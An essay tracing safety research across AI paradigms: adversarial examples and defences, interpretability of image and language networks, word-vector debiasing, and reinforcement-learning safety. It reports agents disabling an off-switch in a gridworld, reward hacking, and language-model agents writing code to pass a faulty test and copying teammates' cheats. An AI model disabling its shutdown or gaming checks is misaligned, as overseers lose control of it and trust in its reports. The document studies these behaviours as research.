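ImageNet accuracy dates both the rise and the fall of convolutional networks, but it has become a poorer guide to choosing an encoder and might not identify the best one today. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared encoders inside one vision-language model and found that ViTs and one family of hybrids with higher ImageNet accuracy made the combined system worse.

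### Adversarial examples and a decade of defences

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep network misclassify an image. Biggio and colleagues had published the same gradient idea for support vector machines and small networks that year, but Szegedy's result concerned deep networks, which had just taken over computer vision following AlexNet's victory in 2012.

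In the usual formulation, the attacker has an image x with correct label y and looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A common limit on the change to each pixel is ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to it, and repeats.

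Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that such small changes work because they add up. Suppose the classifier's score is w·x. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 47. Deep networks aren't linear, but they can behave almost linearly over short distances. This is probably only part of the explanation, since researchers still don't fully understand why the weakness exists.

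Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) developed what became the standard defence, adversarial training. At each step the developer first runs the attack on the current network, then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This makes a network more resistant to the attacks its developer can find, but does not rule out others. A certified defence gives a guarantee instead. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each, and takes the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, greater than one half, then no change shorter than

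R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In practice the defender estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of absolutely.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by less than half a brightness step, so the guarantee holds only for very small changes.

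Most defences had no proof behind them, and many failed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences published in leading venues that other researchers later broke with attacks designed for each one. Researchers responded with public leaderboards that used fixed attacks and excluded defences too obscure to test properly.

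Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most pessimistic assessment in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They write that even the "toy" problem of resisting small pixel changes remains largely unsolved, and that language models have made matters worse in several ways. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had been prominent in breaking earlier defences.

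Certified defences and adversarial training both relied on a limit, ε, on how much an attacker could change an image. An attack succeeded if the change was within that limit and the classifier gave the wrong label. No such limit applies to attacks on language models, because harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Harmful text also has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to evaluate the output.

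The search for attacks also became harder. Text consists of separate tokens, so a small numerical change along the gradient may not correspond to any word. Researchers tried optimising stand-in goals, such as making the reply begin with "Sure", but these searches were often little better than random. In early 2025, human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did.

The title of this paper overstates its argument, which is mainly that progress has become hard to define and track. That is still a serious problem for a defender, who can't tell a good defence from one that nobody has attacked properly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* adds that we shouldn't expect outsiders to break another 50 defences, because attacking large models costs so much. A long-standing defence may then have survived only for lack of testing.

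The problem clearly carried over to language models, where attacks that bypass a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks. The rule that evaluators should design their attack for the specific defence they are testing also carried over. Adversarial training is still used in a looser form, as training on attacks that have already worked or on disturbances to the model's internal activations. The pixel-based attack programs needed heavy changes, and certificates for particular image classifiers don't apply to chatbots.

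The change of architecture caused little of this damage. The attack requires only a gradient, and smoothing requires only a classifier's votes, so both can be applied as easily to a ViT as to a ResNet. They stopped working well when researchers moved from models that choose one of 1,000 labels to models that write open-ended text. A safety programme can therefore depend heavily on the task even if it doesn't depend on any architecture.

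### Features, circuits and curve detectors

The second programme depended more closely on convolution. In March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying neural networks as biologists study cells, one small part at a time. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made three claims, which they described as speculative:

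- Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to something a person can describe.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can read meaningful algorithms from those weights.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

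One of their main tools was feature visualisation, a method for seeing what a neuron responds to. The researcher starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the neuron's activation, using the same kind of gradient as an adversarial attack.

Their best-studied example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The team gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualisation produced curves, and the ImageNet pictures that activated the neurons most also contained them. The neurons responded to artificial curves at the expected angles. When the team rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded as the next neuron's grew.

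The other three arguments used the neuron's connections. The weights leading into a curve detector from a simpler one form a 5×5 grid, and the positive weights lie along a curve. Simpler detectors at a similar angle excite the neuron, while those at the opposite angle inhibit it. Neurons in later layers use its output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the copy behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later described the algorithm and its reconstruction in full.

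This is unusually strong evidence about a few neurons, but other neurons were much harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has 25 possible connections to untangle. The team also found a car detector and saw the next layer spread its signal across neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, provided the features rarely occur together.

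The evidence for universality was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors, and detectors of boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. All four networks are convolutional, and both kinds of feature are simple and appear in early layers. Similar networks trained on similar photographs might well learn the same simple features, so we can't tell from these cases whether features persist when the architecture changes.

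The team wrote that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

Dosovitskiy and colleagues took an early look at what their ViT, an image model not built on convolution, had learned. Its first-layer filters seemed suited to describing fine detail within a patch. In the early layers, some of its attention heads, the units that decide which patches to combine, focused on nearby patches, much as convolution does. Others took in most of the image, which an early 3×3 convolution can't do.

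The terms "features", "circuits" and "superposition" are not specific to images, and they carried over to language models partly because Olah and others from the original group later applied them to transformers. The standard of proof can also carry over, since researchers can still predict the effect of editing a model's weights and then test the prediction.

Most of the interpretability tools built for image networks did not carry over to language models. Feature visualisation adjusts pixels in small steps, and doing the same to a sentence usually produces something that isn't text. Researchers also can't rotate a sentence through a series of angles, as they can an object in an image, or read a transformer's weights as pictures of what they detect. Searching a dataset for the inputs that most activate a neuron still works. The catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons, which took thousands of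 hours to compile, describes only that network and perhaps its close relatives.

The loss was worse because the circuits research came late in the convolutional period. Research on adversarial examples began a year after AlexNet, so it had most of that period to develop. *Zoom In* appeared more than seven years after AlexNet and seven months before the Vision Transformer. *Curve Circuits* came out in the year that convolutional networks lost their lead.

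## Recurrent networks for language, 2014 to 2018

Recurrent networks led in language while convolutional networks led in vision, but they did so for a much shorter time. They overtook the support vector machine in the mid-2010s and lost their lead to the transformer in 2017 and 2018. During those years, fairness researchers tried to remove stereotypes from the word vectors these networks took as input, and interpretability researchers searched the networks for single cells with a meaning people could understand.

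### How a recurrent network remembers

A recurrent network reads a text one item at a time, usually a word or a character, and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a running summary. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the simplest update as

hₜ = tanh(W·[xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

Here xₜ is the current item as a list of numbers, and hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous item, also a list of numbers. The brackets join the two lists, W is the same table of weights at every step, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The network predicts the next item from hₜ.

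This simple version has trouble learning long-range connections. If a word affects a prediction 100 steps later, training has to pass the gradient back through 100 updates, and each update multiplies it by some factor. The gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if that factor is 0.9, and grows to about 14,000 times that size if it is 1.1. Developers can cap the gradient to limit this growth, but they can't recover a gradient that has nearly vanished.

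Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed a network that avoids most of this problem. The LSTM, as it became known, has a second list of numbers, the memory cells c. In its later standard form the update is

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g
hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list g holds candidate new content. The other three, f, i and o, are gates with values between 0 and 1, and the network computes all four lists from xₜ and hₜ₋₁ using learned weights. The forget gate f sets how much old content each cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state.

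For example, one cell could record whether the text is inside quotation marks. At the opening mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so the cell becomes 1. Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so the cell stays at 1 however long the quotation is. At the closing mark, both gates are 0, so the cell returns to 0. Each step multiplies the gradient along the cell's own path by f, so that gradient does not shrink while f is 1.

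The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate. Researchers added it in 2000, according to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015). In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared eight variants of the network on speech, handwriting and music in 5,400 training runs. They found that no variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM and that the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts.

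### The cost of going step by step

A recurrent network can't compute its hidden state hₜ until it has hₜ₋₁, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 updates, one after another. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so a recurrent network leaves much of their capacity idle. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, points out that memory limits this when the texts are long.

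A transformer has no running state, so during training, when the whole text is already available, it can process every position at the same time. Any two words can also interact directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information through every step between them. However, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, or of the number of patches in an image. A 1,000-word text requires a million comparisons per attention operation.

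*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) traces the sequential training to the nonlinear update, here the tanh and the gates that depend on the previous state. Recurrent layers with simpler updates don't have to be trained sequentially, and some current models use them alongside attention.

### Two to four years in the lead

In 2014, 17 years after the LSTM was introduced, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues translated sentences with a pair of LSTMs, one of which read the source sentence into a state while the other wrote the translation from it. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which let the second network look back at individual source words. By March 2015, Greff and colleagues were describing LSTMs as the state of the art on a variety of problems. Google launched a public recurrent translation system in 2016, according to Papernotes' *LSTM*, an unsigned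 history. Recurrent networks also reached the top of Wang and colleagues' rankings of algorithms in language papers that year. Recurrent networks therefore took over between 2014, when they produced their first strong translation results, and 2016, when they led by most measures.

Transformers began to displace recurrent networks in June 2017, when one set a new record in translation after as little as twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) calls the transformer the most common choice for neural translation, citing work from 2018 and 2019. In other language tasks, the change came in 2018, with transformers first trained on large amounts of general text. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that such models held all the top places on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

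Recurrent networks therefore led for about three years in translation and two in language research overall, or four by the broadest definition. Even four years is less than half as long as convolutional networks led in vision, and no other displaced paradigm covered here led for less time.

Part of the reason is that the transformer developed out of work on recurrent networks. Translation researchers had added attention to these networks because they lost information. Once attention worked well, researchers had reason to ask whether the recurrent part was still necessary. The transformer also ran on existing graphics processors and suited them better than the LSTM did.

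### How large was the transformer's advantage?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the advantage as a saving in computation. If an LSTM needs C arithmetic operations to reach a given loss and a transformer needs C/f, the gain is f. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text, then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation:

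LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The small difference between the exponents means that halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation for a transformer and about 30,000 times as much for an LSTM.

Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. Each hundredfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 3.6. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and a gain of 29 at a loss of 2.5. An LSTM needs roughly a hundred times more computation to reach the lower loss. They put the gain at about 77 at the scale of leading models in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimate that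 the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a gain of 352. On a logarithmic scale, this is 72% of all the efficiency gains they could account for by 2023.

The larger figures are very uncertain, because they come from extending curves for tiny models across several orders of magnitude. When the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their estimate of the total efficiency gain from all sources, 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM also had a single layer and no attention, whereas most recurrent translation systems had attention by 2017. The team found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But counting operations leaves out the time saved by parallel training, which would make the practical advantage larger. The finding that the gain grows with scale seems much safer than any particular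 figure for 2023.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, drew a stronger conclusion in a 2021 debate. Measurements from OpenAI had suggested that recurrent networks improve little with size beyond about 100 million parameters. Branwen argued that without the transformer, a laboratory might have spent $10 million on one giant recurrent model, found the result disappointing, and stopped. The field would then have treated small recurrent networks as a mature technology. As evidence, Branwen noted that nobody had since produced a recurrent network that scaled well.

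That evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers who already have transformers have little reason to improve the LSTM. Attention was also popular well before 2017, so it is hard to imagine that nobody would have tried using it alone. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues support the more modest claim that very large LSTMs would have made poor use of compute. Their LSTM's loss was still falling with scale, but more slowly than the transformer's, though the largest LSTM they trained was well below the size at which Branwen expected trouble.

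Because the gain grew with scale, the change was also harder to see coming early on. A researcher who compared the two architectures on small models would have found a less than tenfold gain, which better tuning or a convenient software library might offset. The same comparison at the budgets of a few years later would have left little doubt about which architecture was better.

### Removing gender from word vectors

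Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated that safety research trails a paradigm by about five years. At that rate, it would have missed recurrent networks for language entirely, but some researchers were faster. One group worked on word vectors, which were a common input to recurrent networks but were also used in many other systems.

In this period a word usually had one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular public set of these vectors, with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. Subtracting one vector from another often captures a relationship, so man − woman is close to king − queen, but it is also close to computer programmer − homemaker. The paper described how this could cause harm in a search engine. If two students' web pages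 differed only in the names John and Mary, a search for computer science students might rank John's page higher.

Their remedy was geometric. They estimated a gender direction g, of length one, from the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he". The bias of a word w is then its dot product with g. For every word that is neutral by definition, such as "nurse", they removed that component and rescaled the result to length one:

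w′ = w − (w·g)g

After this step, w′·g is zero. They also adjusted each pair of gendered words so that every neutral word was equally close to both. The vectors still did well on standard tests, and the paper concluded that they "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender bias remained after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The method changes only one direction out of 300, so most distances between words hardly change.

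A clustering program sorted the debiased vectors of the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, half from each side, into two groups without using any labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and 50% by chance. A support vector machine trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. A second debiasing method, which trained new vectors with most of the gender information in one removable entry, did worse on this test, since the classifier was still right for 96.5% of the words.

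These words were chosen for their strong bias, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. The tests also examined only the vectors, not the decisions of a system that used them. But a hiring program could learn from the same leftover pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described such "indirect bias" (for example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football") and had aimed to reduce it, so their method fell short of one of its goals.

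The transformer had taken over by 2019, but it did not cause this failure. Gonen and Goldberg tested the same fixed vectors that the method was built for, and they could have run the same tests in 2016. The transformer caused a separate problem. It also starts with a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, but every layer then changes that vector according to the surrounding text. Editing the initial vectors gives little control over what the later layers compute, so even a perfect version of the method would have needed replacing. Researchers now apply the same subtraction to the activations inside transformers. The 2019 check works there too, since anyone can train a new classifier on whatever remains after the subtraction.

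### Reading single cells

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They coloured the text according to the value of one memory cell at a time. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Another started each line at a high value and decayed until the line ended, which would help predict the line break. Others tracked brackets, comments or code indentation.

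The cell that tracked quotations worked on passages of about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100. The team suggested that it had learned from short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. The LSTM also predicted *War and Peace* better than a conventional model that looked up the previous 20 characters, with a loss of 1.08 against 1.20. The largest saved LSTM file was 11 megabytes, while the conventional model was 3 gigabytes.

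Others soon built software for this kind of inspection, including *LSTMVis* (2016), which displays how hidden states change as a network processes text. But users had already noticed a limit to this approach by 2017, when *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* described a "many-to-many relationship" between hidden units and words, in which one unit responds to many words and one word affects many units. Olah and colleagues later found the same problem in image networks, where a single neuron responded to both cats and cars. A catalogue of readable cells would therefore have left much of an LSTM unexplained, even if everyone had kept using LSTMs.

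The field then moved to transformers, which lack the components the tools displayed. For example, Karpathy and colleagues had measured how often each forget gate was nearly fully open, to find cells that hold their contents for a long time. A standard transformer has no forget gates and no memory cell that persists from one word to the next, so this measurement has no direct equivalent.

### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

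The best-known finding of the period was published two months before the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. When the team fitted simple classifiers to the trained network's state, they noticed that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

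That one unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The team then tested whether the unit also affected the network's output. When they fixed its value at +1, the network generated favourable reviews, and at −1 it generated unfavourable ones, though these sometimes included a positive sentence. This is stronger evidence than coloured text because it comes from an intervention.

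The representation was also quite narrow. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the method's accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to training only on product reviews. That narrow training set may also help to explain why one unit held so much of the information about sentiment.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied sentiment in two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. They used five methods to find a direction in the model's activations that separates positive words from negative ones. The methods found similar directions, and one needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. The direction was spread over many entries of the activation vector, so a search for a single sentiment neuron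 would have missed it.

The two findings are closely related mathematically, because a single unit is a direction that lies along one axis. An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, which somewhat favors storing a quantity in a single cell. A transformer's main activation vector has no such preferred axes. The finding that a certain unit encodes sentiment did not outlast the network in which Radford and colleagues found it, but the more general finding, that a language model can encode sentiment along one direction that affects its output, held up in a different architecture.

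Tigges and colleagues confirmed that the sentiment direction affected the model's output by removing it with the same kind of subtraction Bolukbasi's group had used. On film reviews that a Pythia model had classified correctly, removing the direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. An LSTM has to carry its estimate of sentiment through every step, but this transformer had stored part of it at punctuation marks, where later positions could retrieve it by attention.

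A single direction is only an approximation. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative accounts of 221 events in eight styles, such as formal, casual and child-friendly, and compared the activations of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They averaged the difference between positive and negative versions once over the four tones and once over the four kinds of audience. Both averages pointed almost the same way as a single shared direction, with a median similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. But for individual pairs, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The rest varied systematically with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added a tone component back while Llama was writing, judges preferred the result for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons,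 and the sentiment nearly always stayed the same. Much of the remainder may therefore reflect style, so its size alone doesn't show that sentiment could be recovered after subtracting the shared direction as easily as gender was from the debiased word vectors.

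## Reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch, 2013 to 2019

While recurrent networks were the leading method for language tasks, other researchers were training neural networks to play games by trial and error. This work never produced as many papers as supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but it greatly influenced AI safety. Many safety researchers expected general AI to develop from agents like these, and wrote much of the field's early technical agenda with such agents in mind.

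### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts on an environment in steps. At each step it observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Many methods count later rewards for less, so that

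return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to raise the average return.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, described an environment small enough to work through by hand. A robot crosses a warehouse, drawn as a grid of cells. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, with no discounting. The shortest route takes 8 steps and the alternative takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment. The short route earns 50 − 8 = 42, but it runs through a cell where an off-switch stops the robot half the time. A stopped robot keeps losing 1 point per step until the episode ends at step 100, for a return of −100. The longer route passes over a button that disables the off-switch, and earns 38. The average returns are

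short route: ½ × 42 + ½ × (−100) = −29
detour: 38

A robot that maximises its average return will therefore learn to disable its off-switch, although the rewards concern only speed and reaching the goal.

### From Atari to StarCraft

Q-learning, an older RL method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step the agent moves this estimate towards what it has just observed:

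Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. A short table of estimates is enough for a small grid, but no table can list every possible screen of a video game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a deep network that took raw screen images as input. They trained it on random samples from a store of past experience. The same training setup produced superhuman scores in three games, according to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021). A version published in *Nature* in 2015 played 49 games.

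In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human players, but its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi only by playing against itself. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which also began by imitating people, reached the top league in StarCraft II the same year.

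The end of this period is hard to date because no rival method took the records in games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020. But the largest projects changed direction around 2019, as leading laboratories put more of their computing power into language models, which learn from text before rewards. RL later returned as a way to train those models further, but few people still expected general AI to come from an agent that started with no knowledge.

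### The agent as a model of general AI

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, used Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this definition the most intelligent possible system is AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent that no computer could run. The review described a trend towards generality, with AlphaZero's success at several board games as one example. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wrote that RL could express essentially every economically valuable task people do on a computer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) predicted that agents would interfere with their own rewards more often as they became more capable.

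Some researchers disagreed. Everitt and his co-authors report Eric Drexler's argument that specialised AI tools could together become superhuman without any of them being a goal-directed agent. Others replied that competition would push developers to build agents anyway.

These documents show that RL was the standard model of future AI. They are weaker evidence that anyone expected the game-playing programs to scale up, because the framework covers any system that acts for reward. In that broad sense, the 2018 claim has held up well. Language models now answer email and write software, and developers train them partly by RL. But the assumption that agents would start with no knowledge of the world failed. An agent trained from scratch begins with random moves and no concept of a vase or an off-switch, whereas a language model has already learned about both from text when RL begins.

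### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a learning system might cause accidents. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision.
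- **Scalable oversight:** the robot has to tell litter from lost belongings, although people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave the "increasing promise" of RL as one reason to expect safety problems. It added that RL and supervised learning were not the only paradigms, and that similar problems would probably arise in others.

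Their account of reward hacking was the most detailed. A designer might notice that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They suggested remedies such as capping the reward and adding "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when the agent exploits them. Research on the problem had been mostly theoretical until then, and they called for experiments.

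### Nine small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* supplied such experiments the next year. Its nine environments cover eight problems, including three of the five from 2016 and a form of reward hacking. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers wanted. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if the two functions differ and one of robustness if they are the same. In a robustness problem, the agent has the right goal but something makes it hard to reach.

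In the boat race, for example, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. If it keeps stepping onto an arrow and back again, it makes no progress around the track but gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point every two steps, or 50 in an episode of 100 steps. It would earn the same by completing laps.

The team trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each environment. Rainbow is an improved version of the Atari agent, and A2C adjusts its policy directly. Both scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden measure in four of the five specification environments. The team expected this, because neither algorithm had any way to infer what its designers intended. The results therefore served as a baseline for later methods rather than a discovery about the agents.

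In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the same nine environments as grids of text characters to four language models. The models received no training on the task.

| Environment | Deep RL agents, 2017 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | A2C disabled the switch, Rainbow did not | GPT models did badly, one Qwen model did well by accident |
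| Pushable box (side effects) | Both pushed it where it could not be moved back | Best hidden score 35 out of about 45 |
| Absent supervisor | Both took a forbidden short cut when unsupervised | All four took it, supervised or not |
| Boat race | Both went back and forth | GPT-5-mini did too, one Qwen model completed laps |
| Tomato watering | Both blocked their view of dry plants | Visible score well above hidden score for three of four |
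| Whisky (self-modification) | Rainbow drank it and then moved at random | All near the maximum |
| Lava (distributional shift) | Average scores of −72.5 and −78.5 | Average scores from −55 to −7 |
| Friend or foe | A2C nearly optimal, Rainbow weak against the foe | Scores from 22 to 38 out of about 40 |
| Island (safe exploration) | Both entered the water over 100 times while learning | All near the maximum |

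The language models may have failed in some cases because the prompts didn't describe the goal or the rewards. When Çağatan and Zhao told one Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that another Qwen model scored without that instruction. Good scores can also be misleading, as with the Qwen model that did well in the off-switch environment. It mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had collected it.

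### Reward hacking in training and in teams

Çağatan and Zhao then used RL to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and the hidden measure. Training on the boat race created a gap between the measures for the two largest models. They settled on stepping back and forth, which gave them a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

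The cause was different in 2017. Rainbow and A2C explored by moving at random and needed careful tuning to find the visible reward at all. The language models could read the grid, so they found a rewarding trick almost at once and never tried the better policy. Giving credit for individual steps, keeping a longer record of past moves and prompting the models to explore all failed to help.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied released models that were no longer learning. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

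Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Some of the cheating came from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

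Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when they came before anyone had accepted a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents start cheating in ordinary use.

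The term "reward hacking" now covers more than it did in 2016, when it mainly described an agent exploiting the reward it was maximising. Vaid's models had fixed weights and received no reward during the experiments. They exploited a check described in their instructions, perhaps because earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour, or because they saw a method that worked in the record. The two behaviours are related, but a remedy for one may do little about the other.

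Language models have also shown a danger that the gridworlds could not, since each gridworld agent learned only one small task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models that learned to hack their reward also became more misaligned on other tests at about the time the hacking began, while models that never learned to hack did not. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models hacked but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never hacked.

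### Side effects without impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. The agent maximises

reward − λ × impact

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hard part is defining impact. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a penalty on any departure from the initial state would make the agent resist changes by other people too. A comparison with what would happen if the agent did nothing avoids this, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

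*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines impact as a loss of options. For every state s, the method compares how reachable s is now with how reachable it would have been in the baseline case, and averages the losses:

impact = average over s of max(0, reach_baseline(s) − reach_now(s))

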